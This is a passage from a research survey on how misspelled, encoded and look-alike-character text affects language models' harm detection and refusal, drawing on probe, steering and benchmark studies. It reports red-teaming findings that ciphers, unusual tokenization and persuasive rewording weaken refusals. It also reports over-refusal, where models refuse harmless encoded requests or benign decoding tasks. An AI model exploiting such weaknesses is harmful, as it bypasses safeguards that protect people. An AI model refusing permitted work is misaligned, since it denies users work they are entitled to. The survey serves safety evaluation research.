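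This order is consistent with detokenisation in Llama 2-7B, which needs only the first few layers. The harm signal starts to grow once the tokens have been combined into words. But repairing a misspelling also involves the middle layers, where the signal is already rising. A late repair might leave fewer layers in which to register harm, but none of these experiments tested that.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights responsible for refusal. They took a safety-tuned model and a matching model without that tuning, copied some of the tuned weights into the untuned model, and counted the resulting refusals. Their larger test used 100 harmful prompts that the tuned RealSafe-R1-7B refused and its untuned counterpart answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8.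 The model with the copied feed-forward weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

The researchers next copied feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect of any single block, with 13 refusals of harmful prompts and one of a harmless prompt. A search that added one block at a time chose these layers first in all six combinations of model and test set. But in two of the six, the search chose by the number of other safe answers, because no single block produced any refusals in one and five blocks tied in the other. Copying everything in the second half of the network also transferred more refusals (44) than copying the first half (24), which contains layers 8 to 11.

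The blocks also interact. In the larger test, refusals rose to 64 with six blocks but fell to 61 with seven. The results suggest that feed-forward weights contribute strongly to refusals and that the middle layers help, but they don't identify a self-contained refusal module. They cover two pairs of models and only prompts on which the tuned and untuned versions disagreed.

Harm detection and refusal can also happen at different depths. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, using harmful and harmless prompts in six languages. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer and was largest at the end of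 the network.

Adding the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass boosted refusal words, but the boost faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. When the researchers added it at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random vector of the same size changed about 13%. In this model, refusal seems to develop while the model generates text, including its written reasoning, so a reading taken before the first output token may miss part of the process.

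Kompella and Mahajan conclude that uneven refusal across languages is not a failure to detect harm. This conclusion needs some caution because the harm signal in their data was weaker outside English. The difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 37 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, where probes were also about seven percentage points less accurate. Even if the signal points in the right direction, it may be too weak to produce a refusal reliably.

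### Three ways that noise can change the outcome

If harm and refusal are separate signals, the three explanations for a model's behaviour under noise differ in what happens inside the model. If the model can't read the text, no harm signal forms. If it can, the harm signal may form without triggering a refusal, or the format may trigger a refusal whether or not the harm signal forms.

Two red-teaming studies, which test models with requests designed to expose weaknesses, offer indirect evidence on whether a harm signal can form without a refusal. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) found that models could still interpret phonetically spelled requests but were less likely to refuse harmful ones. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that models still understood much of the text when it was split into unusual tokens, but their safety training became less effective.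 Neither study establishes that a harm signal was present, because understanding a request is not the same as registering its harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that, for plain text, some kinds of adversarial prompt lowered the refusal score while the harm score stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm score as well, and in those cases the model seems to have misjudged the request itself. When they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions, it refused far less, but its harm scores barely changed.

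Distinguishing the three possibilities requires both a decoding test and a measurement of the model's internal state, applied to matched harmful and harmless requests in the same written form. The table shows the results expected in a clear case of each possibility.

| What happens | Can the model restate the text? | Harm signal at the end of the instruction | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery fails | No | Same for harmful and harmless requests | Any rate, similar for both |
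| The harm signal forms without a refusal | Yes | Higher for harmful requests | Low for both |
| The format triggers refusal | Yes | Can still be higher for harmful requests | High for both |

The harm signal is the key measurement because it can show whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones even when its behaviour does not. To identify refusals caused by the format, researchers also need a control that puts ordinary text in the same template, as Zhang and colleagues did. If a model can restate the text but its harm signal does not distinguish the requests, it may have failed to judge the harm of text it decoded, or it may decode the text only when asked.

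Refusal rates cannot replace these measurements. Even comparing the rates for harmful and harmless requests does not reliably show whether a model could read them. Llama-3.1-8B could read look-alike text but refused it almost as uniformly as Mistral-7B refused the bold alphabet, which it could not read. Low refusal rates are also ambiguous, because a model may recognise a harmful request and answer it, or misread the request and answer a different question.

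A refusal rate can also overstate a model's caution. Zhang and colleagues told their automated judge to count a reply as a refusal if it merely repeated the input or was irrelevant. When two other language models relabelled a sample of the verdicts, they classed an estimated 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as repetition or irrelevance, so much of the apparent caution was a failure to engage with the text.

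### What probes can and cannot establish

A probe can detect information that the model does not use. In Sarvam-30B, a direction computed where the model states its decision cleanly separated refused requests from answered ones, yet adding it produced at most one refusal in five trials. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates why a direction that classifies refusals well does not necessarily cause them. Interventions have limits too. Strong steering can push activations outside their normal range. Kompella and Mahajan could also restore refusals by adding a harm signal that was already present, so restoring refusals this way does not show that the signal was missing.

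Probes can also react to surface features. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that harm probes clearly beat a classifier based on words alone when the prompts were designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another.

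Noisy input can also affect a probe's reading because of where the probe reads. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) read a harm direction at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues had done. In 71 of 75 training runs, that token's identity explained the readings. If harmful prompts in the data tend to end differently from harmless ones, a probe can learn the ending. A typo in the last word, or a missing full stop, could then change the reading without changing the request. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how ordinary typos break probes, therefore distinguishes errors near the probe's reading position from errors spread across the message.

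Moving a probe from plain to encoded text is harder still. Zhang and colleagues trained a harm probe on plain requests and applied it to encoded versions of the same requests, where it separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly in all four models. When a model can decode the text, its activations for the two versions lie close together, so the probe may have matched each encoded request to the plain one it had already seen. The result therefore doesn't establish that the harm signal survived the encoding.

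When the researchers tested the probe on requests it had not seen, its AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below its score on plain text in every model, and they withdrew the result. The lower scores are weak evidence that encoding degrades the harm signal, but the researchers do not claim that it does. The probe may equally have missed a signal that lies in a somewhat different direction for encoded text.

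*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) gives some support to that second explanation. Probes trained only on plain text had limited success at detecting harmful content in unfamiliar ciphers, and adding even one family of ciphers to the training data improved their accuracy significantly. The failure of a plain-text probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has not registered harm. Zhang and colleagues think that settling the question will require an intervention to test whether the model uses the signal, as well as more than their 100 requests of each kind.

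## Whether failures lie in reading, recovery or judgment

Probes cannot yet reliably show whether a model has detected the harm in noisy text. Researchers can also ask the model to write down its intermediate results. Given "Teh bakrey opnes at nine", the model first transcribes the string with its errors intact. It then writes what the sender meant, "The bakery opens at nine", and labels the message as harmless. Comparing each output with a reference separates failures of reading (a wrong transcription), recovery (a wrong reconstruction) and judgment (a wrong label for a correctly reconstructed message).

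In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method on Chinese text, much of it offensive, from three earlier collections. The models acted as content moderators, so the results concern judgments of harm and do not show whether a model would refuse a harmful request.

### Altering characters without changing the message

Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. Decomposition writes these parts side by side, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口, roughly like writing "w" as "vv" in English. Cross-script substitution uses look-alikes from other scripts, so 加 becomes カロ, two Japanese katakana.

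The researchers chose the substitutions by hand and tested whether people could read them. Two annotators each saw 572 altered forms without context, and 99.13% of their 1,144 answers named the right character. They identified every cross-script form and 99.08% of the decomposed ones. These percentages imply that only about one form in twenty was cross-script, so the perfect score rests on few examples. The test also used single characters, so it did not measure how well people read whole altered sentences.

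In each text, the researchers marked the semantic anchor, the words that decide the label. In "The soup was lovely but the waiter is an idiot", the anchor would be "idiot". They then made three altered versions of each text, changing only the anchor, only the background (everything else), or both.

A fair comparison of the first two requires the anchor and the background to have similar numbers of alterable characters. If an anchor had eight and its background had two, altering the anchor would change four times as many characters, and any extra damage might come from the amount of noise rather than the importance of the words. In the full set of 980 texts, the two regions differ by at most two alterable characters. In a stricter subset of 157 texts, they have the same number and are also closer in length.

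Each text has one of four labels. "Hostile" covers attacks on a social group, and "abusive" covers other insults and threats. "Benign" includes quotation and criticism of offensive language, and "context-dependent" marks texts too unclear to label with confidence. The researchers count hostile and abusive texts as harmful, and benign and context-dependent texts as giving no grounds for action.

### More misses and more false alarms

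Twelve models from six families labelled the texts, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten of them also received the texts as images. Wang and colleagues paired each altered input with its original under the same model, prompt and format, which gave 176,916 paired evaluations. Their main measure is the share of correct decisions that survive the alteration:

retention = (decisions correct on both versions) / (decisions correct on the original)

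Retention was 75.7%. Harmful misses, in which a harmful text received a non-harmful label or no usable label, rose by 6.1 percentage points, and false alarms rose by 4.7 points. The odd characters therefore made the models worse at telling harmful text from harmless text. If they had only made the models more suspicious, misses would have fallen. The harm gap, measured here with labels instead of refusals and without matched texts, shrank by 10.8 points.

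Altering the text changed many more decisions than the 5.0-point fall in accuracy across the four labels suggests. The paper's results for each label imply that models were right about 50% of the time on original text and 45% on altered text. Almost a quarter of the correct decisions became wrong, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points, but other decisions went from wrong to right and raised it by about 7.

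| Characters altered | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions retained |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Anchor only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |
| All conditions | 5.0 points | 75.7% |

Altering the anchor reduced accuracy more than altering the background, as expected if the models were using the words that matter. The amount of altered text explains little of this difference, since adjusting for it across 124 matched pairs of conditions reduced the gap in accuracy loss only from 2.0 to 1.8 points. But the gap is not always large. When models read decomposed text as images in the stricter subset, retention was 81.6% with the anchor altered and 82.6% with the background altered.

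Models also got 18.4% of their previously correct decisions wrong when only the background text changed and every decisive word was intact. The background may have shown whom an insult was aimed at, or the unusual characters may have changed a close decision. False alarms rose by about the same amount when the background changed (4.8 points) as when the decisive words changed (5.1), which suggests that unusual-looking text has some effect of its own.

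Retention varied widely between models. With text input and cross-script characters throughout, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview retained 91.5% of its correct decisions in the stricter subset, GPT-5.5 retained 66.7% and Intern-S1-Pro retained 43.3%. Which alteration reduced retention more depended on the format. When both regions were altered, average retention in text was 77.8% for decomposition and 66.7% for cross-script substitution, but in images it was 70.2% for decomposition and 74.1% for cross-script substitution. An image preserves the resemblance between カロ and 加, whereas with text input the tokenizer receives katakana. Decomposition leaves the model with two separate characters to join in either format.

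### Telling the model what to expect

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a warning would help. Their standard prompt said that the input might be noisy or malformed. A second prompt said that it might be deliberately disguised, listed the forms the disguise could take, and added that disguise is not itself a violation.

The warning had a small effect on average. In the stricter subset, retention in text rose 1.0 point from 83.6% for decomposition and 1.4 points from 76.2% for cross-script substitution. In images, the gains were 1.5 and 1.0 points, respectively. Some models benefited much more. GPT-5.5 rose from 66.7% to 76.8% on text with cross-script characters throughout, so at least some of its earlier errors occurred because it didn't use an ability it had.

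A third prompt added worked examples of characters and their altered forms. The researchers tested it only on the two Intern models, where it helped less than the warning alone. When characters were decomposed throughout, retention in text was 67.0% with the standard prompt, 78.0% with the warning and 72.4% with the examples added. Changing the images' font from sans-serif to serif helped in some conditions and hurt in others.

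### Where the first error appears

To locate failures, the researchers checked the three outputs in order and assigned each response to the first stage with a mismatch. They used edit similarity to compare the transcription with the displayed text and the reconstruction with the original message. This measure is 1 for identical strings and falls as more characters need changing to turn one into the other. The main analysis required a score of at least 0.85 for reading and 0.70 for recovery, and two further analyses used looser and stricter thresholds.

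| Similarity required, reading / recovery | Reading mismatch | Recovery mismatch | Judgment mismatch | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.65 | 16.7% | 9.6% | 38.9% | 34.8% |
| 0.85 / 0.70 | 24.8% | 12.0% | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.90 / 0.75 | 33.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 25.1% |

Errors appear at every stage whichever thresholds apply, but the ranking of the stages by number of errors depends on the thresholds. Judgment mismatches are the most common in the first two rows, and reading mismatches are the most common in the third.

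These categories describe what the models wrote, and Wang and colleagues say that the categories do not identify internal causes. A model may silently correct a character while copying it, which counts as a reading mismatch even though the model has understood the text. A reconstruction can also pass the threshold with the decisive word still garbled. In one response that the paper gives as an example of a judgment failure, the supposedly recovered text still has three characters split into their parts. The model called that text benign, but it may never have recovered the key word.

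The stages were also only loosely connected. Models gave the right label in about 45% of altered cases, but only 30.4% of responses were correct at all three stages, so about 15% had the right label despite an earlier mismatch. The label was right in roughly 40% of responses with a reading or recovery mismatch, only slightly below the 48% for responses that passed both checks.

Part of the reason is that, under the prompt, models had to answer "benign" if they could recover no harmful meaning and found no clear target or stance, so a model that recovered no meaning at all could still label a benign text correctly. Writing out the steps may also change the result, because a model can use its written reconstruction when choosing the label. In ordinary use, it might answer without writing one.

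Some judgment mismatches have causes other than noise. On original text, models agreed with the reference on 89.4% of benign texts, but on only 51.2% of hostile, 29.6% of abusive and 5.9% of context-dependent ones. Some of these errors only confuse the two harmful labels. People also find the labels hard to apply. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.333 before the researchers settled disagreements, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A model can therefore fail this stage by taking a different but defensible view of a text.

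### Decoding scores as evidence of refusal

Encoded text tests recovery more cleanly because each passage has exactly one correct decoding. In the first experiment by Maskey and colleagues, five models, all since superseded, had to decode 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmful responses, most of which were short opening lines of answers to such instructions. The prompt described the model as a codebreaking expert and included one solved example for each of nine ciphers. Models that could not fully decode a text were to give the closest version they could.

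With *P* as a model's average decoding score on a set of texts, the researchers define two differences:

Δ_instructions = *P*(harmless texts) − *P*(harmful instructions)

Δ_responses = *P*(harmless texts) − *P*(harmful responses)

The researchers want the first difference, which they treat as over-refusal, to be small, and they want the second to be large because a decoded harmful response is harmful text the model has produced. The table gives the share of exact decodings, averaged over the four ciphers they class as easy.

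| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful responses | Δ_instructions | Δ_responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The small differences for Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro are not evidence about safety either way, because these models could hardly decode anything. The same problem affects the stronger models' averages. One of the four ciphers, Bacon's, replaces each letter with a string of five characters, and no model decoded more than 1% of it. Excluding Bacon's cipher raises Claude's two differences to about 0.34 and 0.26.

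The researchers read these differences as signs of refusal or suppression, but small decoding errors can also lower a score. They also report a character-similarity score, on which even gibberish gets around 0.18. On the three-place shift, Claude decoded 99% of harmless texts exactly but only 64% of harmful instructions, and its average similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.70. If the other 36% of replies contained none of the decoded text and so scored around 0.18, the average would be about 0.70. Claude therefore seems to have decoded these instructions either perfectly or not at all, which is the pattern refusal would produce.

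By contrast, its exact decoding on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, fell from 90% to 58%, while similarity fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. Most of the inexact answers must therefore have been close to the original, which makes them small decoding errors rather than refusals. The same is true of GPT-4o-mini on the three-place shift, where exact decoding fell from 58% to 30% but similarity barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92. A drop in exact decoding alone therefore doesn't show whether a model failed to recover the text or refused.

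Near misses are also hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that GPT models recognised the pattern of Atbash but often got the exact text wrong, so a model with a low exact-match score may still have recovered the meaning. A decoding can also get a high similarity score despite losing important information. In one of the harmless examples that Maskey and colleagues print, GPT-4o-mini turned "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations". The decoding lost the subject of the advice but still scored 0.95 because the rest of the sentence was correct.

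### Whether decoding a harmful sentence is itself harmful

Whether a refusal to decode counts as an error depends on whether one thinks decoding a message uses its words or only mentions them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) illustrates this philosophical distinction with "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word, and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. The paper argues that systems that miss the distinction are more likely to misclassify counterspeech, since people who challenge a hateful claim often have to quote it. A model that decodes a threat for a moderator likewise mentions the threat without making it.

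Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *SafeConstellations*, count any refusal of a benign task as over-refusal, whatever the input text contains, though a good response may still include a caution. Their benign tasks are sentiment analysis, translation, decryption and answering questions from supplied documents. They exclude rephrasing because a more persuasive version of a harmful text can itself be harmful.

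This rule is weak because it judges intent by the name of the task alone. Translating dangerous instructions for someone who could not otherwise read them may give that person real help. The paper is also inconsistent about prompts written to manipulate a model. According to the main text, the model should always refuse them, but a note to the data table includes them among the texts that a benign task makes acceptable.

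The rule is also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which Maskey and colleagues wanted models to decode harmful instructions but not harmful responses. Both tasks apply the same operation to different content. The distinction makes sense for responses that contain usable details, but most of the responses in the data were only opening lines. Decoding those adds little danger, particularly since a short program can reverse any of these simple ciphers.

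*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a more workable set of instructions for models. Under these instructions, the model should treat supplied text as material to process and ignore any commands inside it. If the transformation would itself enable harm, the model should give a safer, high-level version or decline the unsafe part. The model must therefore judge both the task and what the output would make possible, and a refusal rate for decoding cannot show which judgment went wrong.

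Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, give newer evidence that models represent the two kinds of refusal differently, although they do not repeat the decoding comparison on current commercial systems. They studied Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, including decryption, and computed one direction for refusals of harmful requests and another for over-refusals, which are refusals of legitimate tasks on sensitive text. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.41 at layer 17. Removing the first direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, a larger reduction than for over-refusals.

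The model's activations grouped much more clearly by task than by whether it answered or refused within a task. This suggests that the model identifies the task even when it wrongly refuses, so the error may lie in how it weighs the task against the sensitive text. But the similarity of 0.41 is an average over tasks, so it does not show how the model represents refusals to decode in particular. The researchers also report a probe that separates the two kinds of refusal perfectly from the first layer, but warn that it may only be detecting differences in wording between the datasets.

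### What better recovery could repair

Perfect recovery would turn each altered text back into its original, so the results on original text show roughly how much recovery alone could achieve. For the average model in *SinoGlyphBench*, perfect recovery would remove the 6.1-point rise in misses and the 4.7-point rise in false alarms. Models would still disagree with the reference label on about half of the texts.

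Better recovery would help most in models that read noisy text poorly. When cross-script characters replaced both anchor and background in the stricter subset, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 33.8%, so better recovery could restore up to 31 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy fell only from 67.2% to 65.0%, and almost all of its remaining disagreements with the reference also occur in plain text, where there is nothing to recover.

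A system can also improve without writing out the corrected text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, test recovery and classification separately, using Korean sentences with changes comparable to "krazy kat" for "crazy cat". They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. XLM-R, a multilingual classifier, scored 95.06 on plain text and 53.66 on altered text when trained on plain text. Training on altered text raised the second score to 89.57, although the classifier outputs only a label, never a corrected sentence. The training and test texts share the same alteration rules, so the classifier may do worse on unfamiliar ones. The classifier must still extract enough meaning to judge the text, a condition that Maskey and colleagues also set for filters that check encoded text before it reaches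 a model.

Better recovery would not help when a model has already read the text. For example, Claude could decode the three-place shift almost perfectly, so more decoding skill probably would not have produced the answers missing from its all-or-nothing results on that cipher. Better recovery also would not help a model that understands a quotation but treats it as an attack.

Better recovery could sometimes make a model less safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that an automated judge had labelled non-harmful. The answers came from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An automated audit classed only 40.0% of them as genuine refusals and 51.5% as either unusable or declined because of the language. The share of genuine refusals among non-harmful answers was 70.1% in English and between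 23.3% and 60.8% in the six other languages tested. If these models understood the other languages better, some of the failed answers would become refusals, but others could become harmful answers.

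## Tests that separate recognition from surface filtering

A model that gives no harmful answer may have failed to read the request, as many of the Chinese and Hindi answers show. Even a refusal does not prove that the model understood the request. Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests written in look-alike characters. It may have recognised the harm in those 99, or it may refuse almost anything written in such characters. Both explanations predict that it will refuse harmful requests, so telling them apart requires harmless requests in the same characters, which a model that recognises harm will answer.

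Few researchers test models with harmless requests that have been rewritten. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers that test models with rewritten requests, using methods such as ciphers and translation. Only one, by Handa and colleagues (2025), reported how often harmless rewritten requests set off false alarms, and for one model the rate reached 40%. *Jailbroken* had included only one harmless control prompt, and scored whether the model answered it correctly.

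Scores that don't count refusals directly can have the same gap. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a model's activations line up with a refusal direction from a safety-tuned reference model. The researchers use harmless prompts to find the direction, but the score averages over harmful prompts only. So does the behavioural measure they check it against, which correlates with the score at 0.93 across 18 models. A model that refused every message would get the maximum on the behavioural measure and probably a high activation score as well. The researchers describe the score as an indicator of how a model handles harmful requests, and warn against reading it as a probability that the model is safe.

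### The harm gap

Written as a formula, the harm gap is:

Δ = *r*_harmful − *r*_harmless

Here *r* is the share of requests that the model refuses. The gap is 1 if the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. It is 0 if the model refuses both kinds equally often, including when it refuses everything or nothing.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs each one with a harmless request on the same theme, such as defamation. Because of this pairing, a model cannot show a large gap just by refusing sensitive subjects. Each model received both sets as plain text, as plain text inside a template that announces an encoding, and in look-alike characters inside that template. Another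 language model, GPT-5 mini, judged which responses were refusals.

| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: look-alike | Harmless: plain | Harmless: look-alike | Gap: plain | Gap: look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

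With look-alike characters, Llama's gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests falls from 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 to 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, while Qwen keeps a gap of 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61. Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rise from 38% to 91% under the encoding, but its refusals of harmless requests rise even more. Looking only at harmful requests would wrongly suggest that Llama handles look-alike characters slightly better than Qwen and that the encoding makes Mistral much safer.

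The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates on harmful requests shrinks from 0.57 in plain text to 0.08 in look-alike characters, while the gap on harmless requests grows from 0.15 to 0.69. With only 100 requests per cell, even identical models would show some gap, so the researchers simulated four identical models 20,000 times to estimate its size. In the first version of the simulation, every model had the same chance of refusing every prompt, and a gap of 0.08 was unremarkable (*p* = 0.12).

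That version did not account for all four models having answered the same prompts, some of which provoke more refusals than others. The researchers therefore set each prompt's chance of refusal to the share of the four real models that refused it. The typical spread fell to 0.04 and the *p*-value to 0.03. The models probably differ slightly on harmful requests, but too little to rank them. On harmless requests, identical models would typically differ by 0.10 or less, far below the observed 0.69.

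The harm gap also shrinks by more than chance would explain in Llama, Qwen and Tülu-3. In Mistral it shrinks by 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.24, so that change may be due to chance.

### What the template contributes

The template-only condition splits the drop in the harm gap into two parts. The drop from plain text to the template-only condition measures the effect of the template, and the further drop to encoded text measures the effect of the characters. The researchers ran all three conditions together in a separate run, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

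| Model | Gap, plain | Gap, template only | Gap, template and look-alikes | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

In Llama and Tülu-3, the template causes most of the loss in the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and Tülu-3's smaller loss from the characters could be due to chance. In Qwen, the template has little effect, and the characters remove the gap. Mistral's gap seems to widen with the template, which raises refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of harmless ones, though this change could also be due to chance.

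*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that the wording of the instructions around ordinary text can also affect whether models refuse. When models judged whether a text was offensive, they tended to refuse more often if the instructions didn't insist on an answer. Llama-3-8B refused 55% of the time under the loosest wording. The wording made almost no difference when models judged whether one sentence follows from another.

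The template-only condition has its own weakness, because the template labels plain text as encoded. A model may react differently to this false label than it would to a true one.

The study also doesn't test look-alike characters without the template. The table shows the losses to characters only inside the template, where Llama had just 0.16 of its gap left to lose. Without it, look-alike characters might reduce the gap by much more or much less. The missing condition is also the closest to everyday use, since people who paste in odd characters by accident don't mention them.

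### Checking that the models read the text

To test whether the models could read the requests, Zhang and colleagues also asked each one to decode and restate the text. They first measured this only for harmful requests, and the models could restate 88% to 98% of those in look-alike characters. However, a model might have refused more harmless requests only because it found them harder to read. When the researchers measured both kinds, the rates were within two percentage points in almost every case. The exception was Tülu-3, which restated 88% of harmful and 78% of harmless requests in look-alike characters. That difference is too small to explain its results.

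A second check deals with replies that only repeat the encoded text, which the judge counts as refusals. When the researchers gave the judge encoded text with no reply, it reported a refusal in all 1,500 cases. They therefore recalculated each harm gap without the repeating replies and discarded the result if the gap changed by more than half the width of its 95% interval. For Llama with look-alike characters, the gap changed by 0.002, below the limit of 0.028.

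Only two of the seven encodings tested, look-alike characters and the bold Unicode alphabet, passed both checks on more than one model. None of the models could read base64. The second check tends to discard encodings with larger harm gaps, so results from the remaining two may overstate how much encodings usually reduce the gap.

The bold alphabet did not reproduce the first result. Llama refused 59% of harmful and 41% of harmless requests written in it, a gap of 0.18 instead of zero. Qwen refused 86% and 9%, a gap of 0.77, which is close to its gap in plain text. Tülu-3 refused 44% and 6%, a gap of 0.38. Mistral could not read the alphabet, so it has no meaningful gap. Llama's complete loss of its gap is therefore specific to that model and the first encoding, and the researchers don't claim that encodings in general have this effect.

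Refusal rates on the harmful requests alone separate the models but rank them in the wrong order. The three models that could read the requests refused between 44% and 86% of them. Mistral ranks first at 100%, although it read none of them, and Llama ranks above Tülu-3, although Tülu-3 has the larger gap.

Similar gaps can also come from opposite faults. Tülu-3 has gaps of 0.45 and 0.38, but it refuses about half of the harmless requests written in look-alike characters and fails to refuse more than half of the harmful ones written in the bold alphabet. A report therefore needs to give both refusal rates as well as the difference.

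### Twelve measurement defects

Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects they found in their own measurements or in common practice, and judge that six make models look safer than they are. The simplest was the lack of a plain-text baseline in the project's first weeks, when it measured refusals only on encoded text. A model that refuses 99% of harmless encoded requests has a serious problem with encodings if it refuses 10% of the same requests in plain text, but the encoding has little effect if it refuses 95% of them in plain text.

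Another defect was in the judge of attack success, a separate program meant to detect harmful answers. It reported successful attacks in 61% to 70% of responses to harmless requests that contained no attack. On harmful requests, its success rate was within one percentage point of the share of requests not refused. The judge was detecting whether a model had answered rather than whether the answer was harmful, so the researchers report no attack success rates. Unlike most of the twelve defects, this one made models look more dangerous than they were.

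Two defects made models seem unable to read text they could read. The software recorded "not measured" as "no", so a condition nobody had tested looked like one where the model had failed to decode anything. The scoring rule for restated text also failed nearly perfect restatements over a single wrong word. Correcting that rule changed 328 results across two models from "could not decode" to "decoded".

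A poor measurement can also pass a statistical test. A probe meant to detect whether a model had decoded the content beat shuffled labels on 14 of 15 encodings. The researchers then compared these results with the probe's results on encodings that the models demonstrably could not read, where any apparent signal had to come from something other than decoding. Only two encodings stood out from this baseline.

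For a time, the researchers also required the check for repeated text without applying it everywhere. They had found that post-training raised Tülu-3's gap on encoded text without bringing it closer to the plain-text gap, but those results predated the check. When they applied it there, it rejected four of nine cells. They suspect that such errors tend to make models look safer because a broken evaluation usually shows no successful attacks, and nobody has a reason to look for a bug when the result is reassuring.

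### Diagnosing a model from its answers

With the checks in place, the two refusal rates and the reading test support a rough diagnosis.

| Can the model restate the text? | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Likely explanation | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any refusal rate | Similar rate | The model did not recover the text, so its refusals say nothing about harm | Mistral, bold alphabet (1.00 and 1.00) |
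| Yes | Mostly refused | Mostly answered | Refusal follows some difference between the requests | Qwen, bold alphabet (0.86 and 0.09) |
| Yes | Mostly refused | Mostly refused | The format or the template triggers refusal | Llama, look-alike characters (0.99 and 0.99) |
| Yes | Mostly answered | Mostly answered | Safety training does not reach this form, or was weak from the start | Tülu-3, bold alphabet (0.44 and 0.06), in part |

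Interpreting the last row requires the plain-text rates. Mistral answers most harmful requests even in ordinary spelling, so if it also answered them in an encoding, the encoding would not be the cause. Tülu-3 refuses 95% of them in plain text, so its drop to 44% suggests an effect of the bold alphabet or its template. Some results fit no row. For example, Llama refuses fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones in the bold alphabet than in plain text.

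Even a well-preserved gap does not prove that the model recognised the intent. The harmless partners share a theme with the harmful requests but may not contain their most alarming words. A model could decode the text perfectly and then refuse whenever it contains one of those words, which would still be surface filtering, applied to the decoded text. Ruling this out requires harmless requests that use the same words as harmful ones. Researchers had developed such tests before anyone measured harm gaps on encoded text.

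### Spelling variants in hate-speech tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English texts for testing programs that detect hate speech. They adapted functional testing, a software engineering method that checks one ability at a time with cases made for the purpose. Of their 29 tests, 18 contain hateful text and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it, such as a statement that quotes an insult to condemn it. They chose the tests based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate.

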